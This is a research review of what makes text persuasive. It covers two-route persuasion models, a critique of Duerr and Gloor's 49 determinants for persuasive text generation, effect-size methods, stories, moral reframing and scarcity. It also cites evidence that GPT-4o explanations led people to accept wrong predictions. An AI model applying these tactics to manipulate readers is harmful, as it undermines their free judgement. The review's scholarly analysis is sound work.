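# What makes text persuasive, and how language models could use it to manipulate

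## What are the determinants of persuasiveness, and how are their effects measured?

Persuasion is the use of communication to change what another person thinks or does while leaving them free to refuse. The study of persuasion goes back to Aristotle, whose *On Rhetoric* attributed a speech's force to the speaker's character, the audience's emotions, the logic of the argument and the context. In the twentieth century, psychologists began running laboratory experiments that varied one feature of a message at a time. Since about 2020, researchers have had a further reason to study persuasion, because language models (programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word) can write a persuasive message on almost any subject in seconds.

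Duerr and Gloor (2021), in *Persuasive Natural Language Generation*, proposed joining the two lines of work. They drew from earlier research 49 features that might make a text persuasive, which they called determinants, and suggested that engineers train text-writing systems to use them. A determinant may be an appeal, such as a mention of what the neighbours do, or a word choice, such as "extremely". To find out whether any of the 49 works, how strongly and on whom, researchers also need an account of how a text changes minds and a way to measure the change.

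The persuader is the party who tries to change someone's mind or conduct, and the persuadee is the person they try to change, which for a text means the reader. Scholars define persuasion differently. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, adopts a definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe that requires intent, success and some freedom on the persuadee's side. Duerr and Gloor also count attempts that fail. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, define persuasion as any change of attitude that results from exposure to a communication, whether or not anyone intended it. By attitude they mean a general evaluation of a person, object or issue. The requirement of freedom separates persuasion from coercion, and is hard to reconcile with Duerr and Gloor's list, which includes direct threats.

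### Weighing the arguments or relying on cues

By the late 1970s, laboratory studies had found that nearly every feature tested, even expert authorship, raised persuasion in some situations, lowered it in others and had no effect in still others. Petty and Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model to explain these mixed results. In the model, a feature's effect depends on how much the reader is thinking. "Elaboration" is their word for careful thought about information relevant to the issue. Readers elaborate when they are both motivated (the topic affects them, for example) and able (they know enough and aren't distracted). They then take the central route, which means they judge the message by its arguments. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on some cue that lets them reach a verdict without weighing the arguments.

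Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a message from the US Secretary of the Treasury in favour of a tax reform. One reader goes to the library, consults tax attorneys, recalculates their own taxes under the new rules and lists the pros and cons. Another accepts the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or rejects it because they find any tax rise unacceptable. Petty and Cacioppo treat elaboration as a continuum with the two routes at its ends, and most reading falls somewhere in between.

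A single feature can also work by either route. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with a man and a woman riding through mountain country, a headline promising twenty reasons why the brand is best, and a list of twenty statements. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar may read the statements and find good arguments in them. For a teenage non-smoker, the statements are only a cue, since having twenty of them suggests that the brand must have some merit. The riders are relevant information about the product to a teenage smoker who cares about a brand's image, but just a pleasant picture to an older non-smoker. So nobody can sort the 49 determinants into arguments and cues by inspecting a text alone, because a feature's role depends on the reader.

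Petty and Cacioppo predict that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, guide behaviour better and resist counter-arguments better than those formed by the peripheral route. An attitude based on a cue fades unless something keeps reminding the reader of the cue.

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken's work led to a related theory, the heuristic-systematic model. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, contrasted readers who work through the arguments with readers who apply a rule of thumb, or heuristic, such as "people generally agree with people they like" or "experts can usually be trusted". Heuristics save effort but are somewhat less accurate, so readers should drop them when being right matters to them. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) list typical triggers, such as the communicator's credentials or group membership, the number of arguments, and the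 audience's reaction. They add that people differ in which rules they have available and how much they trust them. The two models overlap heavily. The main difference for this report is that the peripheral route also includes influences other than rules of thumb, such as pleasant music that makes people like a product.

Chaiken's first experiment shows how one can test such a theory. In it, 183 students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for an unpopular position, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss that topic later, which gave them a reason to think. In this group, six arguments moved opinion by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale and two arguments by about 1.3, while the administrator's likability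 made no significant difference. Among students who did not expect to discuss the topic, the likable administrator moved opinion by 2.6 points and the unlikable one by 1.2, while the number of arguments made no significant difference. About ten days later, the 2.6-point change produced by the likable administrator had shrunk to 1.65 points.

This result is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. The theory requires that the two groups of students differ in what persuades them, but the direct tests of that difference fell well short of significance (p = .24 and .25, where psychologists usually require less than .05). A second experiment, with 80 students, did find the difference. When the proposal was years off, one argument from a likable speaker moved opinion by 4.7 points, and five arguments from an unlikable speaker moved it by 2.2. When the proposal was close at hand, the shifts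 were 2.8 and 3.7 points, though this gap alone was not statistically significant. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with a magazine advertisement. The quality of its arguments mattered more to students with a stake in the product, while endorsements by famous athletes mattered more to students without one.

Later, larger tests have produced weaker results. The Many Labs 3 project repeated a study of "need for cognition", the degree to which a person enjoys thinking, which should make argument quality matter more. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but that need for cognition did not reliably change the size of this difference.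 *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* describes another replication, with an improved procedure and 1,219 people in nine places. Argument quality did matter more to people with a higher need for cognition in this replication, but the effect was much smaller than in the original study and explained at most 2.5 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

The theory is disputed as well as the data. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued that persuasion has only one route, because a cue and an argument are both evidence from which the reader draws a conclusion. Another objection is that researchers frequently use a pretest to identify "strong" arguments, choosing those that prompt mostly favourable thoughts. This makes it nearly true by definition that strong arguments persuade careful readers, so the result is not evidence that sound reasoning is more persuasive. Inattentive readers also don't always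 rely on cues. Druckman describes an experiment in which people who put in little effort followed their party on environmental policy, as the models predict, but followed the arguments on health care, a topic they cared more about.

The two-route models are probably best used as a rough guide. They explain why the same determinant can increase persuasion in one study and have no effect in another, but they are too imprecise to predict its effect on a given reader.

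### Duerr and Gloor's list

In December 2020, Duerr and Gloor used Google Scholar to search ten highly ranked journals in experimental and cognitive psychology and ten in artificial intelligence for articles that combined language technology or artificial intelligence with persuasion or negotiation. They judged 29 of the 844 hits relevant and found another 48 by following citations backwards and forwards from those 29, for a total of 77. One journal, the *Journal of Memory and Language*, appears in both sets of ten with different numbers of hits. More seriously, neither set includes a journal of social psychology, communication or marketing, the fields in which most experiments on persuasion appear. The citation search partly filled this gap, but the reference list still contains no meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of any determinant.

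They sorted the 49 determinants into four categories:

- Benevolence has 8 entries, all meant to make the request seem valuable to the reader.
- Linguistic appropriacy has 14, which concern wording and its fit with what the reader expects.
- Logical argumentation has 12, among them analogies, reasons and connecting words such as "moreover".
- Trustworthiness has 15, from appeals to authority and politeness to the matching of a text to its reader's personality.

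The eight benevolence cues are easiest to grasp in one setting. Suppose a hospital wants its staff to give blood.

| Benevolence cue | What the persuader does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemplification | Supports a claim with individual cases | "Last winter, for instance, the maternity ward ran short twice." |
| Appeal to morality | Calls an act right or wrong | "Giving blood is the decent thing to do." |
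| Non-monetary terms | Adds something that matters to the reader and costs the persuader little | "You can have my parking space that day." |
| None-acceptable terms | Finds out what the reader will not accept and removes it | "You can't do mornings, so here are the evening slots." |
| Outcome | Names a consequence of the act | "Your blood could help a surgical patient this week." |
| Regulatory fit | Speaks of gains to a reader who seeks gains, and of losses to one who avoids losses | "This keeps the blood bank full", or "This stops the blood bank running dry." |
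| Scarcity | Points to rarity or urgency | "Only four places are left on Friday." |
| Social proof | Points to what others do | "Most people on your floor have signed up." |

Duerr and Gloor's category of linguistic appropriacy includes amplifiers, words such as "extremely" that raise the intensity or certainty of a statement, and their opposites, downtoners ("slightly", "somewhat"). They put hedges, words such as "seem" or "tend" that mark uncertainty, under logical argumentation, although they describe both downtoners and hedges as ways of voicing doubt. Linguistic appropriacy also includes lexical overlap, the share of words that two stretches of text have in common, but the term's meaning changes between their table and their discussion. In the table, it is overlap between the sentences of one text, which makes the text easier to follow. In the discussion, they credit it with meeting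 the persuadee's expectations about language, which is a claim about how a text matches a person and needs separate evidence.

The categories have a weak basis. Duerr and Gloor took them from "6 ways to persuade anyone of anything", a Business Insider article by Jayson DeMers, which advised readers to be confident, use logic, make the request seem beneficial to the other party, choose words carefully, flatter, and be patient. They attached an academic theory to each category. For benevolence, they chose cognitive dissonance, the theory that people feel discomfort at conflicting beliefs and try to reduce it. The match is loose, since that theory gives no reason to put parking spaces or deadlines in the category.

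Many of the sources cited for individual entries did not test persuasion. The only source for amplifiers, downtoners and two other entries is *A Comprehensive Grammar of the English Language*, which classifies such words but does not measure their effect on opinions. Other entries rest on WordNet, a dictionary-like database of word meanings, on a database of word frequencies, or on readability research. One of the two sources for "seeking comprehension", the advice to understand the persuadee before arguing, is an engineering paper about deceptive robots modelled on ants. The source for hedges, by Tan and colleagues, did study which arguments changed people's minds in an online forum. The persuasive effects of the other entries described here are hypotheses.

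Scarcity fits the benevolence category least well. It may raise the value a reader sees in an offer, but a deadline doesn't benefit the reader, and the persuader in Duerr and Gloor's own example applies pressure by hinting that impatient superiors are pushing for action. Their example of social proof, a car that the neighbours will see, is also a poor fit because it appeals to status and doesn't involve anything the neighbours themselves do. The scheme also separates principles that psychologists usually keep together. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) lists the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence as reciprocation, consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. Duerr and Gloor put social proof and scarcity under benevolence, consistency and the returning of favours under logic, and authority under trustworthiness.

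Duerr and Gloor say there are fourteen logical determinants, but they list eleven in their table and count twelve in their summary. The twelfth, "Odd Numbers", has no definition, example or source in the table, yet their total of 49 depends on it.

The list also has a more serious problem for anyone hoping to build on it, since it doesn't give the direction or size of any determinant's effect. It recommends both words that strengthen a claim and words that weaken it, without explaining when to use each. Duerr and Gloor do say that no determinant is enough on its own and that no single approach suits every case. They also expect a human to edit and send whatever the system writes, and they hold that person fully responsible. They offer their review as a starting point for research, and it is a useful inventory of ideas for that purpose.

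In their next study, *What Makes a Message Persuasive?*, Duerr, Lange and Gloor (2021) asked nine people, among them a diplomat, a private investigator and a marketing manager, to each revise an email of about 180 words that either applied for a loan or asked for a promotion. The writers thought aloud as they worked and took about 25 minutes on average. They adjusted tone and formality, reordered points, mirrored the recipient's manner and gave examples, and they used several items from the list. But no bank officer or manager read the results, so the study did not test whether the revisions made the emails more persuasive. The interviews are evidence of what writers believe is persuasive, and most of the list came from such beliefs.

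### Benevolence cues and perceived goodwill

Benevolence cues, which are features of a text, differ from perceived goodwill, a term from research on source credibility (how readers judge the person behind a message). Perceived goodwill is the reader's belief that the persuader cares about the reader's interests, so researchers can measure it only by asking readers. A reader may believe this of a friend who writes "please see a doctor", even though the message uses hardly any of the eight cues, and may not believe it of a salesman who uses all eight.

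Chaiken's experiments come close to measuring whether an audience thinks a speaker has its interests at heart. Her students rated the administrator on scales such as warm, sincere, trustworthy and unbiased, though no scale measured this directly. In the first experiment, the man who praised undergraduates was rated higher on all of these and on expertise, although the praise had no bearing on his competence. In the second, the flattering speaker seemed warmer and friendlier but *less* sincere. He also gave one argument where his unpleasant counterpart gave five, so it is unclear whether the flattery or the thin case made him seem less sincere. Either way, a persuader cannot assume that friendly touches in a text will make the reader feel cared for.

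### Measuring the difference a feature makes

The cleanest test of a determinant is an experiment that randomly assigns readers to different versions of a text. In much research on wording, researchers instead collect existing messages and look for features that the successful ones share. Such studies can cover thousands of real arguments, but a word associated with success may not cause it. For example, confident people may use "extremely" more often and also argue better.

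Experiments on persuasion use two designs. In a message-against-control design, some people read the persuasive text and others read nothing, or something irrelevant, to measure the effect of the whole message. In a message-against-message design, everyone reads a persuasive text, either with or without the feature of interest, to measure what that feature adds. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021), a review of 30 such features, illustrates the distinction with stories. Comparing a story with no message shows whether the story is better than saying nothing, but someone who has already decided to send a message needs to know whether a story beats a plain argument. If one leaflet raises support by 10 points and another by 12, both leaflets work, even though the difference between them is only 2 points. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that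 small differences like this don't show that persuasion is weak, because readers of their results often draw that conclusion.

Researchers report the size of an effect in several units. The standardized difference, d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

The correlation r expresses how closely the outcome goes with the version a person read, from 0 for no relation to 1 (or −1) for a perfect one. For two groups of equal size the two convert easily:

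r = d / √(d² + 4)

An r of 0.10 is equivalent to a d of about 0.20. If half of all readers overall answer yes to a yes-or-no question, an r of 0.10 means that 55 per cent say yes after the more persuasive message and 45 per cent after the less persuasive one.

Recent studies of language models commonly report persuasive effects in percentage points. The effect is the difference in mean agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who were exposed to persuasion and a control group. Because this is an average, a five-point effect may mean that everyone moved by five points, or that one person in ten moved by fifty and the rest did not move.

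Among Chaiken's less involved students, for example, the likable administrator's message moved opinion by 2.59 points on a 15-point scale, relative to a control group, and the unlikable one's moved it by 1.18. On a scale from 0 to 100, those shifts are about 18 and 8 points. Likability therefore added about 10 points, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.4 and an r of roughly 0.2, based on her test statistic. The same study can be reported as "18 points", the effect of the likable administrator's whole message, or as "r = 0.2", the effect of likability alone. Comparing a percentage-point effect for a whole message directly with an r for a single feature is an easy mistake to make in this field.

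Pooling many experiments raises another problem, which is how far an average can guide the next writer. A meta-analysis gives a mean effect with a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range in which that *mean* plausibly lies. A prediction interval is the range in which the effect should fall in the next study or use. In outline:

confidence interval = mean ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

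Here SE is the uncertainty about the mean, τ (tau) is how much true effects vary between studies, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. More studies shrink SE, so the confidence interval can become very narrow. They don't reduce τ, because it reflects real differences between effects rather than sampling error.

Suppose 30 studies of some feature give a mean r of 0.10, an SE of 0.02 and a τ of 0.12. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.14, so one can be fairly sure the feature helps on average. But the prediction interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.35, and the feature would backfire in roughly one use out of five. O'Keefe and Hoeken warn against using I², which many meta-analyses report, to measure this variation, because I² is only the *share* of the observed variation that chance does not explain. They also exclude features with fewer than ten studies, because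 the prediction interval would be too imprecise to be useful.

All of this assumes that the study measured persuasion, but many measure something easier, commonly how persuasive people say a message seems. *Can I Influence You?* presents a questionnaire for this purpose. In one of its studies, an argument from expert opinion scored highest, with a mean of 5.00, and an argument from the reader's earlier commitment scored lowest, with 3.84. These scores measure impressions, and a reader can find a message persuasive without changing their opinion, or find it crude and still move towards its position. The datasets that Duerr and Gloor recommend for training also measure different outcomes. One holds 16,000 pairs of arguments with crowd workers' judgements of which is more convincing, another has political speeches marked where the audience applauded, and a third has conversations in which one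 person tries to get another to donate to charity. A system trained on the speeches would learn what gets applause, which may not be what changes opinions.

Attitude change is a more useful measure than a rating of the message, and behaviour is more useful still, but each is harder to measure. Measuring attitude change requires a control group or a measurement beforehand, and ideally a second measurement some time later, as in Chaiken's telephone survey. Druckman notes that behaviour does not always follow from attitude, because social norms, emotions and a person's control over the act also affect it. This may matter less when comparing two versions of a message. O'Keefe and Hoeken treat attitudes, intentions and behaviour as interchangeable, because earlier work by O'Keefe found that the average advantage of one version over another was the same for all three. That finding does not extend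 to the effect of a whole message, which may shift agreement by ten points and still leave behaviour unchanged.

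## Do examples and moral appeals persuade?

Researchers have tested examples and moral appeals, two of Duerr and Gloor's benevolence cues, in hundreds of experiments. On average, both make text slightly more persuasive. How much they help, and whether they backfire, depends on the reader and on what the writer would otherwise have written.

### Three meanings of exemplification

In research on persuasion, exemplification can mean marking an example, using a single case as evidence, or telling a story. A phrase such as "for instance" only tells the reader that an example is coming. An exemplar is a single case used as evidence, such as the maternity ward that ran short of blood. A story, or narrative, follows people through connected events. In *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, Shen, Sheer and Li (2015) count anything as a narrative if it has an identifiable structure,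 is set in a particular time and place, and carries a message about the topic.

These categories overlap in practice. Shen and colleagues' definition includes anecdotes and testimonials, many of which are little more than a single case, while Bigsby and Bigman distinguish exemplars from narratives. The meta-analyses in this field cover cases and stories, but they do not test whether adding "for instance" to a sentence makes it more persuasive, although that is the easiest of the three for a text-writing system to do.

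### Why one case can outweigh a statistic

Suppose a patient must choose between two knee operations. Of 100 people who had operation A, 90 recovered fully, compared with 60 of 100 who had operation B. These statistics favour A, but the patient then reads about Ruth, who had operation A and can no longer climb her stairs.

If Ruth was one of the 100, the figures already include her, so her story should change nothing. If she is an extra case, A's recovery rate falls from 90 per cent to 89.1 per cent (90/101). For B to look as good as A, the patient would have to count Ruth as 50 people, since 90/150 is 60 per cent. Yet Freling, Saini and Yang (2014) point out in *Involved but Inaccurate* that people often set aside more accurate statistics for an anecdote.

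A single case sometimes deserves extra weight, such as when Ruth shares a rare condition with the patient or the patient has good reason to distrust the hospital's figures. But a persuader who wants to steer people away from operation A has at least ten disappointed patients to choose from, and can mislead readers with a true account of any one of them.

Exemplification theory uses memory to explain why single cases persuade. According to *Exemplification Theory in Health and Risk Messaging*, people store simple, concrete and emotionally arousing depictions more readily than abstract ones, and so recall them more easily when they later make a judgement. On this account, the patient would remember Ruth's stairs more easily than the 90 per cent figure. Bigsby and Bigman note that critics find little empirical support for many of the theory's predictions and assumptions.

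Stories may also persuade by absorbing the reader, which researchers call transportation. The story takes up the reader's attention, imagination and emotions, leaving less capacity for counter-arguments. This doesn't fit easily with the two-route models, because an absorbed reader is neither weighing arguments nor looking for a shortcut.

Personal experience is also hard to dispute. Timmerman Report's *Scientists love data and data reveal most people prefer anecdotes* (2021) describes research in which people saw their moral opponents as more rational when those opponents based their position on personal experience rather than facts. This finding is about respect, though, and people can respect an opponent without changing their own position.

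People also appear to rely on anecdotes more when they feel anxious and vulnerable. *In crisis, people trust feelings over facts* (Booth, 2020) reports this finding from a meta-analysis of this "anecdotal bias" by the marketing researchers Traci Freling, Ritesh Saini and others.

### What the meta-analyses found

A 1997 meta-analysis by Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss found statistics more persuasive than stories. Later meta-analyses seem either to find stories and cases more persuasive or to have mixed results.

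| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Studies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistics against stories | Allen and Preiss | 16 comparisons, 1,836 people | r = 0.101 in favour of statistics, or 0.044 in O'Keefe and Hoeken's re-analysis |
| Stories against non-narrative health messages | Shen and colleagues | 34 comparisons from 25 studies, 9,330 people | r = 0.063 in favour of stories |
| Messages with a case against messages with base rates or no case | Bigsby and Bigman | 26 effects, 5,480 people | 0.26 in favour of cases (an r of about 0.13 if the figure is a standardized difference) |
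| Anecdotes against statistics | Freling, Saini and others | 61 papers | Anecdotes ahead on emotionally engaging issues, statistics ahead on others |

A story advantage of about 0.04 would fit both Allen and Preiss's data and Shen and colleagues' health studies, although Shen and colleagues say that their finding contradicts the earlier one. O'Keefe and Hoeken re-analysed Allen and Preiss's data with a method that allows the true effect to vary between studies, and the confidence interval ran from 0.139 in favour of statistics to 0.051 in favour of stories. For the health studies, the interval ran from 0.028 to 0.105 in favour of stories. A later analysis pooled 65 direct comparisons, with 13,113 people, and found a gap between stories and statistics of r = 0.016, which is not distinguishable from zero.

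Part of the remaining difference comes from what the story or case was compared with. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found mixed results when stories were compared with statistics, but an advantage for stories over other kinds of message. The choice of comparison probably also helps explain Bigsby and Bigman's larger figure, because some of their comparison messages had no example. It explains less about Shen and colleagues' result, because nearly all of their comparison groups read factual arguments about health risks.

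Whether anecdotes or statistics persuade better also depends on the issue. In the Freling meta-analysis, anecdotes did better when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the reader was personally affected, and statistics did better in the opposite cases. Shen and colleagues' studies were all about health, so stories should have done well in them. Stories did help to persuade people to get screened (r = 0.091) or take precautions (0.075), but not to give up smoking or drinking (−0.008).

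Researchers disagree about whether statistics and stories affect different outcomes. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), another meta-analysis, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories influenced intentions more. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) likewise found that stories raised intentions and the sense of risk, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on other conditions. If so, O'Keefe and Hoeken miss a real difference by treating attitudes and intentions as interchangeable. But the difference doesn't appear in Shen and colleagues' data, where stories had an r of 0.060 for attitudes and 0.044 for intentions.

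Shen and colleagues found that printed stories had a weak effect, with an r of 0.048, just short of significance, compared with 0.086 for audio and video stories. They conclude that stories work better when people hear or watch them, but the difference was far from significant (p = .33). Length may matter more. Printed stories of 400 words or more had an average r of 0.071, compared with 0.007 for shorter ones. That comparison is based on 22 pairs of messages, and the longer stories may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they were made.

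None of these effects is large. At an r of 0.063, about 53 per cent of readers say yes after the story and 47 per cent after the plain message. The prediction interval for stories against other messages runs from −0.107 to 0.237, so turning a plain health leaflet into a story would probably make it slightly more persuasive but could make it slightly less so. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, the effect is similar for appeals that identify an individual victim (r = 0.052) and somewhat larger for vivid messages (r = 0.150), which suggests that concrete detail may persuade more than the mere presence of a person.

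Research on language models also uses "narrative" to mean any explanation in ordinary prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people guess whether a student passed a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation by the model in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their answers more accurate. This is a useful warning about fluent explanations, but it isn't evidence about storytelling, because the experiment did not compare a story with the same content in another form.

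### Moral appeals as a tactic

Research on moral appeals began by studying what persuaders do. In 1967 the sociologists Marwell and Schmitt listed sixteen "compliance-gaining" tactics, or ways to get another person to do something. The list includes promises, threats, reminders of past favours and the moral appeal, which they defined as telling people that they are immoral if they do not comply. According to *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection* (Boster, 1977), Marwell and Schmitt wrote one message for each tactic in each of four situations, such as a father trying to get his son to do homework, and asked 608 undergraduates which of the 64 messages they would use.

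No one in the study received a message, so it provides no evidence on whether moral appeals work. Boster also found that the categories overlapped. For example, "Your friends would be proud of you if you did well in math" could count as an appeal to other people's esteem or as a prediction of good consequences. His re-analysis explained most of the answers by a single factor, how unpleasant the persuader expected the listener to find the message. People were more willing to use unpleasant messages when they thought the request was for the listener's own good.

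Later experiments did measure effects. *Forced to Face the Truth*, by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, pooled more than 400 studies of moral reminders, which governments, companies and charities use to encourage people to act for the good of others. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, or an r of about 0.12, and the reminder significantly backfired in 12 per cent of studies. *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (University of Groningen, 2026) reports another meta-analysis, in which Sylvia Xu and colleagues found that moral appeals change behaviour, and do so more when they also mention social norms or use a negative framing.

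These results are encouraging for a hospital that wants blood donors, but they are less informative about political persuasion. Most people already agree that giving blood is good and may only need a reminder, while a persuader on a contested issue often faces readers who think the opposing position is the moral one.

### Moral messages and moralized attitudes

Psychologists call an attitude moralized to the extent that its holder sees it as a matter of right and wrong. If one person favours recycling because it saves the city money and another because they think waste is wrong, only the second has a moralized attitude. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review evidence that people with moralized attitudes give way less to group pressure and change their minds less in response to arguments.

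*Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty, 2019) reports two studies that gave people either a moral or a practical argument against their existing view, on topics that included recycling. The moral argument worked better on people with strongly moralized attitudes, and the practical argument worked better on people whose attitudes had little moral basis.

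The pattern has a simple form:

advantage of the moral message = a + b × M

Here M is how moralized the reader's attitude is, a is negative and b is positive. For illustration, if M ran from 0 to 5, a were −1 and b were 0.4, the practical message would work better on readers below 2.5 and the moral message on readers above it. A study that averaged over its readers could then find no difference between the messages, even though nearly every reader would be persuaded more by one than the other.

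The formula compares two messages, so it doesn't contradict the finding that moralized attitudes are hard to change. A moral argument may work better than the alternative even if neither works well.

### Moral reframing

A moral argument can appeal to values that the reader doesn't share. Moral foundations theory, which rests on surveys of thousands of people in many countries, proposes five kinds of moral concern. American liberals tend to put more weight than conservatives on preventing harm and on fairness, while conservatives tend to put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. Moral reframing means arguing for a position using values the reader already holds, for example by defending military spending to liberals as a route to social equality.

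People rarely appeal to the other side's values unprompted. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, asked 93 liberals to write a few sentences that would convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a chance of a $50 bonus for arguments that worked. Although 86 per cent made a moral argument, only 9 per cent appealed to conservative values, while 74 per cent appealed to liberal values and 34 per cent contradicted conservative ones (an argument could fall into more than one group). Conservatives who wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language were no more likely to appeal to their readers' values.

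Feinberg and Willer then tested reframed arguments in four more studies. Stanford News (2015) reports that conservatives responded better to arguments for same-sex marriage and national health insurance that drew on conservative values, and liberals responded better to arguments for military spending and making English the official language that drew on liberal values. The six studies had 1,322 participants in total, according to Quartz's *The smartest, most effective way to win any political argument*. The reframed arguments apparently worked by making the policy seem closer to the reader's values.

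People can recognize a reframed argument as effective even if they wouldn't have thought of it. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024), 73 per cent of 249 American liberals chose a conservative-sounding environmental message over a liberal-sounding one for a conservative audience. Those who refused mostly wanted to stay true to their own values. Some people thus don't reframe because it doesn't occur to them, and others because they have scruples, but neither obstacle would stop a language model that a persuader had instructed to reframe.

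Later results are mixed. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla describe two studies in which reframing worked. In a field experiment by Kalla and colleagues, conversations fitted to each person's stated values increased support for abortion rights. In a study by Kaplan and colleagues, reframed videos weakened conservatives' anti-mask beliefs for at least a week. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla also list five studies in which reframing failed or only partly worked, including one by Day and colleagues in which it changed the attitudes of conservatives but not liberals.

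*Green and Good?*, a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, tested five moral frames in messages about climate change. Matching the frame to the reader's values did not increase support for climate policy, but a mismatched frame made the message seem less effective. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* (2025) similarly found that appeals to the other side's political values hurt more than appeals to the reader's own values helped. Much of the apparent benefit of matching a message to the reader's values may therefore come from avoiding mismatched ones, which a neutral message also does.

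Feinberg and Willer have suggested that some messages failed because they did not stir the right moral emotions or sounded wrong to the reader. This is plausible, especially for Day and colleagues' messages, which were only a sentence long. But it is also convenient, since it could explain any failure. To test it, researchers would have to rate the messages before finding out which ones worked.

### Can moral language harden opponents?

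Moral appeals can make disagreement worse even when they persuade, which is the main objection to them. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* reports three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, on messages opposing crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Both moral and non-moral messages persuaded people. The moral messages also made people less willing to compromise and more likely to see the issue as a matter of right and wrong. Non-moral messages made people less likely to see it that way.

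Defenders of reframing reply that the effect depends on whose values the message invokes. A liberal who lectures conservatives about fairness may harden their opposition, but one who appeals to loyalty gives them a reason to agree based on their own values. The evidence on mismatched frames supports this reply, but the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because some of the people who became less willing to compromise in these experiments had been persuaded by the message. A reframed argument could persuade a conservative to support a liberal policy and leave them just as unwilling to compromise on it. Together with Luttrell and colleagues' results, this also suggests that moralizing an issue makes later practical arguments about it less effective, including those from the same campaign.

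It is less clear how often this happens on older political issues. Many people probably had no firm view of hiring algorithms beforehand, so the experiments mainly show how moral language shapes a fairly new attitude. *Green and Good?* looked for harm on climate change, a much more familiar issue, and found no sign that matched moral frames worsened people's views of the other side.

Reframing can also go wrong when the persuader guesses at the reader's values. *Putting morality to work*, a University of Delaware dissertation, tested reframed messages about COVID-19 boosters and safe sex education on conservative Christians. It found that such messages may sometimes provoke more anger and counter-arguing when they use moral foundations as a stand-in for what the audience feels strongly about. Kalla and colleagues had less need to guess because they fitted each conversation to values the person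 had expressed.

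## Do scarcity and social proof persuade?

Scarcity and social proof are also on Duerr and Gloor's list of benevolence cues, but unlike a moral appeal, neither explains why the request is good. Both seem to have small positive effects on average. But the evidence on scarcity comes almost entirely from studies of shopping, and several attempts to replicate the best-known experiment on social proof have failed.

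### Three kinds of scarcity

A hospital that wants its staff to give blood could mention a limited quantity ("We have only four places on Friday"), a limited time ("Booking closes at noon") or high demand ("Friday is filling up fast"). Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, sort product scarcity in much the same way. Readers compete with each other when places are limited, whereas under a deadline everyone who acts in time gets a place. A message about high demand is also social proof, because it shows that other people want the thing.

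Researchers have proposed several reasons why scarcity might persuade. Readers may infer that something is good because it sells out or because its supply is restricted. They may also fear losing a freedom. According to the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, people who feel that their choices are shrinking want to restore them, and they find the threatened option more attractive. A deadline also leaves less time to think, which should push readers towards the peripheral route.

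An accidental shortage helps separate the first two explanations. If a shop runs short of bread because a delivery van broke down, the shortage is no evidence that the bread is good, but it still threatens customers' freedom to buy some.

### The cookie experiment

In *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) created such a shortage with chocolate chip cookies. They told 134 female students that they were testing consumer products and sat each one in front of a jar holding either ten cookies or two. A second experimenter then came in. In some sessions he swapped a jar of ten for a jar of two, explaining either that his own participants had eaten more than expected or that he had taken the wrong jar by accident. In others he made the opposite swap or only checked the supply. The student tasted a cookie and rated how much she would like to eat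 more, from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all).

| Cookies in the jar at the end | Swap because others ate more or less than expected | Swap because of an accident | No swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Ten | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Students wanted the cookies more when the jar held only two, more still when the supply had just dropped from ten to two by accident, and most when it had dropped because of demand from other people. The effect of the accidental drop fits reactance, although two cookies may also just have seemed like fewer to students who had seen ten. The extra effect of high demand suggests that the students drew conclusions from other people's choices. They thought the cookies should cost about 66 cents a pound in the high-demand case, compared with 51 cents when the jar had held two all along. But scarcity did not affect how good they said the cookies tasted.

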